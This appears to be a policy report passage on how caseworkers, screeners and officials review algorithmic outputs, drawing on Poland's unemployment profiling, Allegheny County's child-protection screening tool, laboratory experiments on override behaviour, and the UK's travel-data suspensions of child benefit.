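In the Dutch municipality that used Avola, an outside adviser suspected that having to justify a disagreement in writing might discourage caseworkers from disagreeing. Poland's job centres had this requirement from 2014 to 2019, when software sorted unemployed people into three groups and counsellors had to type in a reason to change someone's group. Counsellors almost never made a change. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff needed a supervisor's approval to reject their software's strongest recommendation, but they rejected it about a third of the time.

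The Polish software determined what employment help a person could apply for, such as training or money to start a business. Allegheny's tool helps child protection staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and a mistake can leave a child in danger or put a family through a needless investigation. The tool isn't used for benefit decisions, but it is useful for thinking about them because a fault made it show wrong scores for a time, and researchers could see whether staff followed them.

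### Three profiles from 24 questions

A Polish counsellor profiled each person by completing a 24-question form on a computer. The software filled in eight answers from existing records, such as age, education and time out of work. The counsellor asked the other 16 questions aloud and picked each answer from a fixed list. Every answer carried points, which determined the profile. The labour ministry advised counsellors not to show the list to the people being profiled, because it feared those people would give whichever answers got them more help.

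The government described what each profile offered when it gave its reasons for a later bill, in a document published by the Sejm, the lower house of parliament. Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed* gives the share of people in each profile.

| Profile | Intended for | Help available | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Independent, active people | Mainly job offers, with some training, vouchers or start-up money in justified cases | 2% |
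| II | People needing intensive support | Almost everything the job centre had | 65% |
| III | People furthest from work | Special programmes, supported employment, work in social cooperatives | 33% |

Profile III offered little in practice because its programmes depended on local councils, which had shown no interest in running them. Poland's audit office concluded that this greatly reduced people's chances of returning to work.

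Unemployed people had no real human alternative to the software. Anyone who refused profiling lost their registered unemployed status for 120 days the first time and up to 270 days after repeated refusals.

The law said that a profile should reflect a person's needs, but the formula was not based on evidence about those needs. In a 2025 article comparing the algorithm with the law, Mazur and co-authors found that the ministry had adjusted the formula on pilot data to put about 20% of people in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III. It later changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15%. Counsellors could check whether someone's answers were accurate, but they had no independent standard for deciding which profile was correct.

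### One change in 172 profiles

Counsellors could reject the computer's profile and choose another, and did so in 0.58% of cases. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, takes this figure from a letter the ministry sent to job centres in 2015. Sztandar-Sztanderska had also studied the system for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organisation.

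Almost half of counsellors (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once, so many knew how to use the option, but they hardly ever did. Counsellors had an average of 234 unemployed people each in 2014. If each counsellor profiled that many, the low overall rate works out at about 1.4 changes per counsellor, or just under three for each counsellor who made any. The rate may have risen later, since *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) puts it at below 4%.

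One reason is that changing a profile took more work than accepting it. The counsellor had to write a justification, which the ministry could inspect, and saw an on-screen warning that the system recorded every change. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, staff feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned their decision.

Counsellors also had little time for each interview. The average interview lasted 5.2 minutes in December 2014, according to ministry statistics. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less, which leaves at most 15 seconds for each required question. At one understaffed office, counsellors saw 60 to 70 people a day soon after the system began.

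Counsellors may also have accepted profiles because they thought the computer was more objective than they were, though there is little evidence that they did. The ministry promoted this idea, contrasting the software's "objective" results with the "subjective" judgement of staff. But when the government surveyed 327 job centres in 2016, 44.6% said profiling did not help them direct support better, and another 21.4% found it hard to say whether it was useful. Offices answered the survey, so individual counsellors may have had more faith in the system. Still, the results suggest that many counsellors accepted profiles without being convinced by them, which automation bias alone would not explain.

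The ministry's handbook also described the override narrowly, as a way to change a profile when counsellors noticed a discrepancy between a person's attitude and her answers. This made it a safeguard against dishonest applicants, when it could also have been a way to correct the software.

Some counsellors had a practical reason to leave people in profile III, because moving someone out meant more work for the counsellor and possibly worse results for the job centre. One told the researchers that she did not have to "take care of them" and could spend the time on people she could help. Job centres with better employment results received extra money, which they could pay out as staff bonuses, so the centres also gained by concentrating on the most employable people.

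*How context matters* (2025), a study of the Polish system, groups the influences on counsellors' oversight under policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. It argues that earlier research focused on the mental limits that lead people to over-rely on automation and neglected the conditions they work in. The Polish evidence supports this, although nobody has measured how much each condition contributed to the low override rate.

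### Changing the answers instead

The override rate doesn't include cases where counsellors influenced the answers before the software calculated the profile, which was the easiest way to disagree. Counsellors often had to do this anyway because the listed answers did not fit people's lives. The question about what made it difficult for the person to find work had 22 possible answers, but homelessness and a criminal record were not among them.

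Counsellors dealt with this in different ways. One chose "too much competition" if a homeless person's main problem was the lack of an address, and "lack of job-search skills" if it was personal hygiene. Another looked for a related problem that was on the list, such as poor health. Some made sure that homeless people ended up in profile III, which gave them access to less help, whatever their score would have been. In effect, these counsellors made the decision themselves.

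Other answers depended on conditions the form could not record. Someone might agree to commute three hours a day if the pay was good enough, and the counsellor had to decide whether this counted as being willing to commute. Counsellors might also skip a question because they thought they knew the answer. Unemployed people could not correct any of this because they did not see what the counsellor had entered.

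The override rate doesn't include these choices, because a counsellor who steered the answers toward profile II and then accepted the result would appear to have agreed with the computer. The 0.58% therefore covers only open disagreement, and the total rate of disagreement could be much higher.

### The Constitutional Tribunal and the end of profiling

Poland's human rights ombudsman challenged the system in the Constitutional Tribunal in 2016. He argued that a profile could exclude people from help that the job centre offered to others, so they needed a proper way to contest it. The minister replied that an appeal body would have to judge a conversation that nobody had recorded, according to the Tribunal's full judgment (Trybunał Konstytucyjny, 2018). The ministry could have answered this practical objection by keeping better records or letting people check their answers.

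In June 2018, the Tribunal ruled that the constitution did not require a separate appeal against a profile (Trybunał Konstytucyjny, *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed*, 2018). But it struck down the provision that let the minister set the profiling rules by regulation, partly because rules on collecting personal data belonged in an act of parliament. The provision would lapse after 12 months.

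In a separate notice to parliament, Trybunał Konstytucyjny (2018) pointed out that the law did not specify whether the computer's result was binding, and said that an act of parliament had to settle this. Counsellors could change the result only because the handbook and the software allowed them to. A power that exists only in a manual is easy to remove, and Australian aged care assessors lost theirs when their department revised its guidance.

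The government decided to abolish profiling instead of writing new rules for it, and proposed 14 June 2019 as the end date. Flaszyńska (2020) attributes the decision mainly to the ruling and to the job centres' own evaluation, in which 54.1% called the system too inflexible. Under the government's bill, job centres could offer any unemployed person any form of help the law provided. The system ended without a ruling on whether the counsellors' review had protected anyone.

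### How Allegheny County scores a report

Allegheny County's child protection hotline receives about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). A call screener decides whether to "screen in" each report, or send it for investigation. Since August 2016, screeners have had a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help them. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) gives the most detailed account of how they used it.

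The tool uses two statistical models. One estimates how likely the authorities are to remove a child from home, and the other estimates how likely someone is to report the child again. Both use county records on everyone connected with the report, including their contact with child welfare, public benefits, the criminal justice system and behavioural health services. The tool converts each estimate to a score from 1 to 20 and shows the screener the highest score for any child in the report.

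A removal score of 18 or more also triggers a "mandatory screen-in" label, but a screener can still decide against an investigation if a supervisor approves. The label depends only on the removal score, so if a child scores 12 for removal and 19 for another report, the screener sees the 19 but no label, and can close the case without a supervisor's approval.

The screener has also heard the call, which may reveal an immediate danger missing from old records. She can look up the records herself and may know that another team has just investigated the family. The county therefore did not expect screeners to follow the score every time.

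### What screeners did with wrong scores

For a time, some of the tool's database searches wrongly returned zeros, so the score on the screen could be too high or too low. The county later recalculated the scores from corrected records. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the two scores for each report and looked at what the screener had decided. They left out reports that the law required the county to investigate and those about families already under investigation, which left 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

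Screeners paid attention to the tool. The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the launch, but it chose them differently. Among reports whose corrected score qualified them for the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% before the launch to 71% after it.

They followed wrong scores less often than right ones:

| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All reports with the mandatory label | 66% |
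| Reports with the mandatory label by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11–15 shown, but the true score was higher | Almost 60% |
| Other reports with a score of 11–15 shown | About 30% |

The last two rows are the strongest evidence that screeners noticed errors. Screeners saw similar scores but investigated the underestimated reports about twice as often. These investigations also seem to have been worthwhile, since the county went on to provide services in more than half of them, compared with 15% for the other reports in that range. Nobody can make the same comparison for reports that screeners closed, because no investigator visited those families.

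Screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. They overrode 43% of the mistaken mandatory labels, compared with 34% of all mandatory labels, so most of the mistaken ones still led to an investigation. Some of those investigations may have been justified, since a report with a modest score can describe a serious danger.

In the study, a "wrong" score was one that differed from what the model would have produced with correct data. Screeners could often make up for missing records because they could see the records themselves. The study does not show whether they could tell when the model misjudged a child even with correct data.

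The recalculated scores may also have included information that the county learned only after the call, such as the suspected abuser's identity. If that information came from an investigation, it could make the screener's decision look better informed than it was. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought such changes had little effect on the scores.

### Racial disparity and accuracy

Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues examined in a 2022 paper what would have happened if the county had followed the tool automatically. They found that Black children would have been investigated much more often than white children, and that the gap was smaller in screeners' actual decisions. In April 2022, county staff told the researchers that the data contained errors and sent a corrected set. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial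 Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, and the number of children in the analysis fell from 51,750 to 35,697.

| | Original data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Tool alone: Black children investigated | 71.0% | 67.9% |
| Tool alone: white children investigated | 51.0% | 50.0% |
| Screeners using the tool: Black children investigated | 61.8% | 50.2% |
| Screeners using the tool: white children investigated | 52.8% | 43.1% |
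| Tool alone: accurate decisions | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Screeners using the tool: accurate decisions | 46.5% | 50.4% |

The finding on disparity held up with the corrected data. The gap between Black and white children was 17.9 percentage points for the tool alone and 7.1 for screeners. However, the size of the tool's gap depends on the cut-off. The percentages for the tool alone match the shares of children it rated high-risk, so the calculation assumes that the county would investigate all of them. If the county had automatically investigated only children with the mandatory label, it would have investigated 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children, a gap of 11.7 points. That is still wider than the screeners' gap, though far fewer children would have been investigated.

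The comparison is also with a fully automated system that the county never used. Before the county introduced the tool, screeners investigated 50.5% of Black children and 42.7% of white children, according to the corrected data, a gap of 7.8 percentage points. Screeners kept the tool from widening that gap, but it narrowed only slightly, to 7.1 points, once they were using the tool.

After the correction, the tool was two points less accurate than the screeners, rather than 4.5 points more accurate. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not tell from the data which was better. They had measured accuracy by the outcomes the tool was built to predict, which can depend on the screener's decision. For example, a child is more likely to be removed from home if someone investigates the family. Screeners also had different views about which outcomes mattered, so they were judged partly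 on a task they were not trying to do.

Workers' overrides made the results less unequal than the tool's recommendations, but it is unknown how many of those recommendations were mistaken. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) therefore goes too far in saying that workers reduced bias by overriding "erroneous decisions".

A later field experiment in child protection, *Better Together?* (2025), compared decisions made with and without access to a risk score. Access reduced the racial gap in investigations among children with low scores. The researchers suggest that a low score may have prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. The experiment suggests that a score can sometimes correct a human bias, whereas in the Allegheny comparison the screeners moderated the tool's effects.

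By 2021, 26 US states had considered using predictive analytics in child welfare, according to a survey by the American Civil Liberties Union. Allegheny County was still using its tool when Stapleton and colleagues wrote about it in April 2022. These studies don't show whether the county uses it in 2026, and the findings on its screeners come from 2016 to 2018.

### Why the override rates differed

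Polish counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles, while Allegheny screeners rejected 34% of mandatory labels. These rates are not directly comparable, because the Polish rate covers every profile and the Allegheny rate covers only the most serious recommendations. Neither measures how accurate the decisions were. But the difference is so large that working conditions probably explain some of it.

| | Polish counsellors | Allegheny screeners |
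|---|---|---|
| Information | An interview, most of which went into the score | The call itself, plus direct access to county records |
| Time | 5.2 minutes per interview on average in late 2014 | Enough to inspect the records, but not measured |
| Supervision | The ministry could inspect any change | A supervisor had to approve some changes |
| Professional discretion | Allowed by a handbook, to catch inconsistent answers | The score was one factor among several |
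| Cost of disagreeing | A written reason for every change | Approval needed only to reject a mandatory label |

Researchers have documented these conditions, but not how much each one affected the override rate. De-Arteaga and colleagues believe that access to the original records was a key reason screeners caught errors. This is convincing for the database fault, since a screener could see a family's history even when the tool treated it as missing. A Polish counsellor had less to compare the score with, because she had entered most of the information behind it herself.

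The suggested effect of experience is harder to assess. Allegheny's screeners had learned to make decisions before the tool existed, and newer staff might rely on it more. But Polish job centre staff had also decided whom to help without software before 2014, so such experience cannot be enough to produce frequent overrides.

The effort of disagreeing can't explain the whole difference either. Asking a supervisor for permission seems at least as much trouble as typing a reason, yet screeners did it often. Within Allegheny, though, screeners needed no approval to investigate a report with a low score, and they corrected underestimates more reliably than overestimates, as one would expect if effort mattered. This could equally be because they worried more about leaving a child in danger than about an unnecessary investigation.

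Workload may have pushed Allegheny's screeners to override high scores and Polish counsellors to accept the profiles they were given. With the corrected data, Allegheny's tool rated about 59% of Black and white children as high-risk, but the county investigated only about 47%. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the county was investigating as many reports as its resources allowed, in which case screeners had to turn down some high-scoring reports whether or not they doubted the scores. Polish counsellors saved time by accepting profile III, since they could meet people with that profile as rarely as twice a year.

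Allegheny County also let outsiders examine more of its system than Poland did. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) describes how the county had researchers review the ethics of its tool before the launch and evaluate its effects afterwards. The county also disclosed the database fault. Poland's ministry refused to publish its scoring rules until a court ruled against it in 2016. Allegheny's openness may not have made its screeners any better at catching errors, but it allowed others to check whether they caught them.

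## Experiments on whether reviewers catch algorithmic errors

Records from Poland and Allegheny County show what officials did with a computer's output, but rarely whether the output was right. In an experiment, researchers can decide which outputs will be wrong and who sees them. They can check whether people follow wrong advice, step in where it matters most, and improve the decisions they change. But the experiments are less realistic, because many participants were students or online volunteers and the tasks were ones such as judging a made-up criminal case or predicting a test score.

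### Wrong advice that people reject can still mislead them

For *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) recruited 150 people from Spain to judge whether defendants were guilty. Each person read three cases, each with seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. They also saw an assessment that supposedly came from an AI system, and in the third case it contradicted the witnesses. About half the participants saw the AI's assessment first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement on a new screen. The others gave their own judgement before seeing the AI's assessment.

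Only 25 of the 150 accepted the wrong assessment, but most of the others did not choose the right answer either, because they could also rate the probability of guilt as "medium". The middle row of the table was calculated by subtraction.

| Response to the AI's wrong assessment | Saw the AI first (76 people) | Judged first (74 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted it | 15 (20%) | 10 (14%) |
| Changed it to "medium" | 35 (46%) | 32 (43%) |
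| Changed it to the answer the witnesses supported | 26 (34%) | 32 (43%) |

People overrode the wrong assessment 83% of the time but corrected it only 39% of the time. An agency that tracked only its override rate would miss this difference. A benefits official might similarly doubt a fraud flag but ask the claimant for more documents instead of clearing her.

The wrong assessment also affected people's own judgements. Of those who judged the case before seeing the assessment, 66% gave the right answer, compared with 37% of those who judged it afterwards, even though the assessment was no longer on the screen.

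A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, used only statements that clearly pointed one way. About 23% of participants accepted at least one of the three wrong assessments, and only 30% corrected all three. The participants were lay people, and the "right" answers came from other volunteers' ratings of the statements. Caseworkers have training and legal rules to rely on, but their evidence is seldom this one-sided.

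Agudo and colleagues modelled their screens on RisCanvi, software used in Catalonia to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. Officials there disagree with it 3.2% of the time, even though only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. These figures are not clear evidence of extreme deference, because the 18% covers only high-risk ratings, whereas the 3.2% appears to cover all ratings. If most ratings are low-risk and most of those prisoners do not reoffend, officials would usually be right to agree. A second person must also approve any change to a RisCanvi rating, whereas the volunteers in the experiment needed no approval.

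### Professionals who knew the software could discriminate

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested people who make similar decisions at work. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose whom to hire or lend money to from each of 12 pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and decided how much of a loan to pay back.

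A third of the professionals had no AI advice. Another third used a "generic" model that included gender and nationality and strongly favoured men. The rest used a "fair" model that left out both. The researchers warned users of the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They were still as likely to follow it as the other group was to follow the fair model, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

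EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that overseers were equally likely to follow either kind of system, but EU Policy Lab (2024), summarising the project for the Commission, said that they "largely ignored AI advice". Both statements would be true if neither model changed many choices. The advice did have some effect, since the fair model reduced but did not eliminate gender bias. It did not reduce nationality bias, and Germans and Italians each tended to prefer applicants from their own country.

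The payments may explain why the warning had so little effect. Professionals were paid more when the applicant they chose did more sums or repaid more of the loan, but they earned nothing for being fair. The researchers measured the generic model as about 91% accurate and the fair one as about 85%, although they did not test either on a separate set of people. Professionals who wanted to earn more therefore had a reason to follow the generic model even if they disapproved of it. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. Benefits staff can face the same conflict, as Polish counsellors did when their job centres earned bonuses for good employment results.

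### Agreeing with advice that confirms a belief

Reviewers may also follow algorithmic advice more readily when it matches their existing beliefs or stereotypes, which is called selective adherence. *‘Just like I thought’* tested this by giving Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition. This habit helps officers catch the software's errors when their intuition is right, but it also leads prejudiced officers to reject correct recommendations that contradict their prejudices.

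Agudo and colleagues describe a similar result from Green and Chen, who asked participants to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Participants were more likely to follow the algorithm when it rated a Black defendant as high-risk or a white defendant as low-risk.

People may be as selective in accepting advice from other people as from algorithms. In experiments on evaluating teachers, participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This tendency did not differ significantly between predictions from an algorithm and predictions from a human expert. The experiments found no evidence of automation bias, or general deference to the algorithm, when a prediction contradicted other information about the teacher.

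An average can hide differences in how often reviewers catch errors for different groups. Suppose an office wrongly flags 100 claims from each of two ethnic groups, and its officials catch 70 of the errors in one group and 30 in the other. The office catches half of the errors overall, which may seem acceptable if no one checks each group separately.

### Do reviewers step in when the error is large?

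A reviewer does not need to fix every small inaccuracy if she reliably stops the serious ones. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested whether people do so, using 292 participants, just over half of them students at ETH Zurich. Participants predicted how American high school students had ranked in a national maths test, on a scale from 0 to 100. They saw nine facts about each student, such as family background and favourite subject, and a recommended prediction from either a statistical model or another person. The researchers told them that both sources were wrong by 15 to 20 points on average. They let 184 participants change the recommendation and made the other 108 accept it.

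Reviewers who could change recommendations did so 63% of the time, so they were not simply approving whatever they saw. But they changed only 60% of the least accurate recommendations, which were wrong by at least 26 points, compared with 64% of the rest. They also made smaller changes to the least accurate ones, averaging 9.6 points compared with 11.3 for the rest. They were no less likely to change a recommendation from the model than one from a person, but their changes to the model's recommendations were slightly smaller.

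The difference between 60% and 64% is small, and participants had little chance of doing much better because they saw the same nine facts that the model had used. If a student with an unpromising profile scored very well, the model's prediction would be badly wrong, but participants would have no way to tell from those facts. The experiment is therefore a reasonable guide to how well people review a risk score when they have only the data behind it, but a much weaker guide to how well an official reviews a decision when they can compare a database entry with a payslip.

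In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) studied experts making real decisions with more information than the software had. They worked with a selective American university on 19,545 applications in its 2022 admissions round. Two models, trained on slightly different past data, each gave every applicant a score from 1 to 10. The models were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to 73% of applicants. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw.

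This let them measure how much the choice of score affected an applicant's chances. They called the effect algorithmic sensitivity:

algorithmic sensitivity = average of (*Y* with the higher score − *Y* with the lower score)

Each applicant's file showed only one of the two scores, so the researchers compared university admission rates between groups of applicants. Showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically different from zero. Larger gaps between the two scores had no consistent effect either.

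A modest effect is still possible. The margin of error runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points, and only about 4% of these applicants got in, so a one-point increase would improve an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The two scores also differed by only about two points on average when they disagreed. More importantly, the experiment could not show whether officers catch errors, because there is no correct answer about whom to admit. Officers who ignored every score would have a sensitivity of zero, but they would miss good advice as well as bad.

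### Knowing about an error and leaving it alone

Nearly all these experiments let people disagree with the algorithm as often as they liked, but real offices have limits, such as the number of housing places or a manager's patience. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a caseworker who can make only a limited number of overrides.

Suppose she has two decisions left and one override. There is a 50% chance that an override would help in the final decision, and when it helps, the average benefit is 10 units. Saving the override is therefore worth 5 units. If overriding the current recommendation would gain only 4 units, she should accept it, even though she knows it is the worse choice for that case. Someone looking only at the record might mistake this for automation bias.

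According to the model, how often the reviewer should override depends on how much the benefits of overriding vary between cases. Their overall size makes no difference, because doubling every benefit also doubles the value of waiting. If a few cases involve very large benefits, such as getting someone out of danger, she should save her overrides for them. She has less reason to wait if the benefits are all similar.

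The researchers compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers place households in emergency shelter or in scarcer transitional housing. Caseworkers departed from the usual pattern in favour of one type of accommodation more often when places of that type had recently become free. They also departed from it more often on Mondays and early in the financial year. This is consistent with rationing, but staffing and intake schedules could also explain the timing. The researchers had to infer the usual pattern from past placements, so an override in their data does not necessarily mean that a caseworker rejected a computer's advice. The study was not an experiment, but it is closer to benefits work than the laboratory experiments are because it covers real caseworkers allocating public help.

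### When overrides make decisions worse

A reviewer who catches many errors can still do more harm than good if she also overturns correct outputs. In the symbols used earlier for the override rate, review reduces the number of errors only if:

*e* × *r* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

The left side is the share of outputs that officials correct, and the right side is the share that they make wrong. Suppose software produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and officials correct half of the wrong ones. This prevents 25 errors, so review reduces the total only if officials wrongly overturn fewer than 25 of the 950 correct outputs, or about 2.6%. If only ten outputs are wrong, correcting half prevents five errors, and officials can wrongly overturn no more than four of the 990 correct ones. Reviewers therefore have to be more selective when the software is more accurate. This calculation treats all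 errors as equally harmful, but a wrongful refusal can harm a claimant much more than a small overpayment harms the state.

In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, people who could change the algorithm's recommendations made slightly less accurate predictions than people who had to accept them. Their predictions were wrong by an average of 18.0 points, compared with 17.4. They changed almost two-thirds of the recommendations but were not selective enough to improve accuracy overall. They were also more confident in their predictions, rating their confidence at 48 out of 100, compared with 41 for those who had no choice.

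For example, suppose a recommendation is 5 points too low and someone who does not know this moves it by 10. It will end up either 5 points too high or 15 too low, so the average error doubles to 10. If the recommendation had been 20 points too low, the same change would leave it either 10 or 30 too low, and the average error would still be 20. Uninformed changes therefore make good recommendations worse on average without improving the worst ones.

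Studies of judges show why accuracy may not be the only test. Lee and colleagues describe research by Stevenson and Doleac on Virginia, where judges received risk scores when sentencing people for serious crimes. Higher scores led to longer sentences, but judges were lenient with young defendants who had high scores, and they used the scores less over time. Public safety did not improve as hoped, though a judge who thinks young people deserve a second chance might not regard that as a failure.

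In Kentucky, by contrast, judges' discretion widened racial disparities. Albright found that after a reform set a default bail decision based on risk scores, judges were more likely to override the default with harsher conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial of another pretrial score and found that giving it to judges had little overall effect on their decisions or on defendants' later behaviour.

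Benefit decisions usually leave less room for such differences in values. If the law sets an income limit, even a well-meaning official who overrides a correct calculation has made an error. But some benefit laws give officials a choice. Australia's, for example, let them decide whether cancelling a jobseeker's payment was appropriate. Comparing those decisions with a model's prediction would ignore the judgment that officials are there to exercise.

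### Why the results conflict

The experiments asked people to do very different jobs, and some of those jobs are much closer to reviewing a benefit claim than others.

| Experiment | Evidence the reviewers had beyond the software's data | Nearest equivalent in benefits work |
|---|---|---|
| Agudo and colleagues | Witness statements that contradicted the output | Checking a flag against documents in the file |
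| Sele and Chugunova | None | Reviewing a risk score using only the data behind it |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | None with the generic model | Choosing between applicants for limited help |
| Lee and colleagues | Recommendation letters and school counsellors' reports | Assessing someone's needs with a score in the file |

Extra information probably matters most, since without it a reviewer can improve on the software only by using the same data better. Lee and colleagues describe a trial at Georgia State University in which advisers used an algorithm to help decide which students needed attention. About two-thirds of the advisers' interventions seemed to rely on knowledge the algorithm lacked. Allegheny's screeners had similar advantages when the database fault hid parts of a family's history. But extra information is not enough, since participants in Agudo and colleagues' study had clear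 evidence against the AI's answer and still moved towards it.

Knowing how accurate the software is can also change how people use it. Agudo and colleagues did not tell participants that the AI was wrong in a third of cases. They describe an earlier experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which people learned that a program was right 68% of the time, and only a minority changed their predictions after seeing its answer. Those people had also made their own predictions first, so either that or knowing the program's accuracy could explain the result.

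Feedback is another difference. Sele and Chugunova gave none in their experiment because people who use such systems often do not find out quickly whether a prediction was right. Benefits officials have this problem too. An official who approves a wrongful refusal may never learn of the mistake if the claimant does not appeal. But feedback does not always help. Earlier research summarised by Lee and colleagues found that people who saw an algorithm make mistakes began to discount its forecasts, even when it was still better than the human alternative.

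### Explanations, and deciding before seeing the output

The limited evidence on explanations is disappointing. In *‘Just like I thought’*, explaining a recommendation had no effect on officers' trust in it. Explanations may still have helped officers notice mistakes, because a good explanation should increase trust in sound advice and reduce it in bad advice, and these effects could cancel out. The Joint Research Centre showed the professionals in its experiment how each characteristic had affected the software's rating, and the generic model still led to discrimination. Everyone with AI advice saw these explanations, so the experiment did not measure their effect.

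Neither experiment tested explanations that show the official which fact to check, such as the distance to the childcare centre in the Dutch example, which are the most useful kind for a benefits office. The professionals choosing between applicants could not check anything.

People have done better when asked to decide before seeing the algorithm's output. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Green and Chen in which participants estimated the probability that defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. Those who made estimates both before and after seeing the algorithm's estimate were the most accurate. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants tried to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. When the AI was wrong, those who had answered first did better and followed it less often, though some still did.

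Agudo and colleagues' own results show a weakness in this remedy. People who judged first were 66% accurate before they saw the AI's wrong assessment, but their accuracy fell to 43% when they then had to confirm or change it. This was not significantly better than the other group's 34%. In the second experiment, 31% of those who judged first corrected all three wrong assessments, compared with 30% of the others.

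Deciding before seeing the AI's assessment can also delay useful advice. In the first experiment, when the AI was right, 63% of participants who saw its assessment first judged both cases correctly, compared with 35% of those who had to judge before seeing it. This difference disappeared in the larger second experiment, so deciding first may do little harm when the evidence is clear.

An agency could keep the benefit by recording the official's first judgement and not letting the same official change it after seeing the software's answer. Agudo and colleagues suggest using AI to give a second opinion and having an independent auditor or committee examine disagreements. An auditor who did not know which answer came from the software would be less likely to favour it. This arrangement would cost more than ordinary review, but only when the official and the software disagreed, and it would not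 help when both made the same mistake.

### Changing the software, and testing reviewers with planted errors

The Joint Research Centre's experiment suggests that correcting the software can sometimes achieve more than asking people to monitor it. Removing gender from the model reduced gender bias, whereas warning people about the biased model did not stop them from discriminating. Participants also asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. Telling reviewers to use their judgement does little to help them if they don't know whether their employer wants them to prioritise accuracy, fairness or speed.

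An agency could test whether reviewers catch more errors in their own office than in experiments by adding made-up claims with known mistakes to their normal workload. It would have to make sure that none of these claims led to a payment or a letter. The claims would have to look ordinary, and errors would have to be much rarer than the one in three that Agudo and colleagues used, or reviewers would learn to expect them. Telling reviewers afterwards what they had missed would also give them feedback that they seldom get from real cases.

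For each planted error, the agency should record whether the official noticed it and whether she managed to change the result, because training in spotting errors can help only with the first.

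## The United Kingdom: payments stopped and claims selected before a person decides

In most of these experiments, reviewers saw an output before it affected anyone, but Colorado's fraud holds stopped claimants' money before an official had checked their cases. Something similar happened in the United Kingdom in 2025, when HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, stopped child benefit for 23,794 claimants because travel records suggested they had left the country. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most other benefits, is testing a model that selects which claims its staff review. Both bodies say that officials make the decisions.

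### How a holiday could look like emigration

Child benefit goes to about 6.9 million families. At 2026–27 rates, it pays £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each further child. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, and entitlement ends after eight weeks abroad, according to BBC News' *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*. But HMRC may hear nothing from a family between a child's birth and 16th birthday, so it can keep paying for years after the family emigrates.

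The fullest account of how HMRC tried to fix this is *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog. In a 2024 pilot, HMRC sent the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants to the Home Office, the interior ministry. The Home Office compared them with airline passenger records and returned the names of people who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks.

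A short trip could look like a long absence if the return journey is missing from the records. For example, if a family flies to Spain on 1 August and back on 8 August, but the records show only the departure, by late October the family seems to have been away for 12 weeks.

The Home Office used only flight data, so its records could miss people's returns. People who flew out and came home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel seemed never to have come back, as did those who flew from Belfast, returned to Dublin and crossed the land border into Northern Ireland. Airlines submitted passengers' details before departure, so people who cancelled at the last minute could also appear to have left. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* describes a woman who lost her payments over a flight she didn't board because her child had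 an epileptic seizure at the gate.

These gaps do not explain every case. Simon Pilbrow and his family flew from Heathrow to Vienna for a five-day holiday in 2023 and returned to the same airport, but HMRC told him it had no record of his return, according to The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*. The National Audit Office mentions incorrect travel records and records attributed to the wrong person, either of which could cause such a mistake.

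### The employment check that HMRC dropped

HMRC knew that the travel data could not establish where someone lived. In the pilot, experienced staff therefore searched the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, through which employers deduct tax from wages, for signs that the claimant had kept a job in the UK. Staff needed some judgement, because an occupational pension or a salary from an international employer is weak evidence of where a person lives. The check could not help self-employed people, who are not in the system. The check removed 527 of the 4,183 matches that HMRC investigated, or 13%, before anyone contacted the family.

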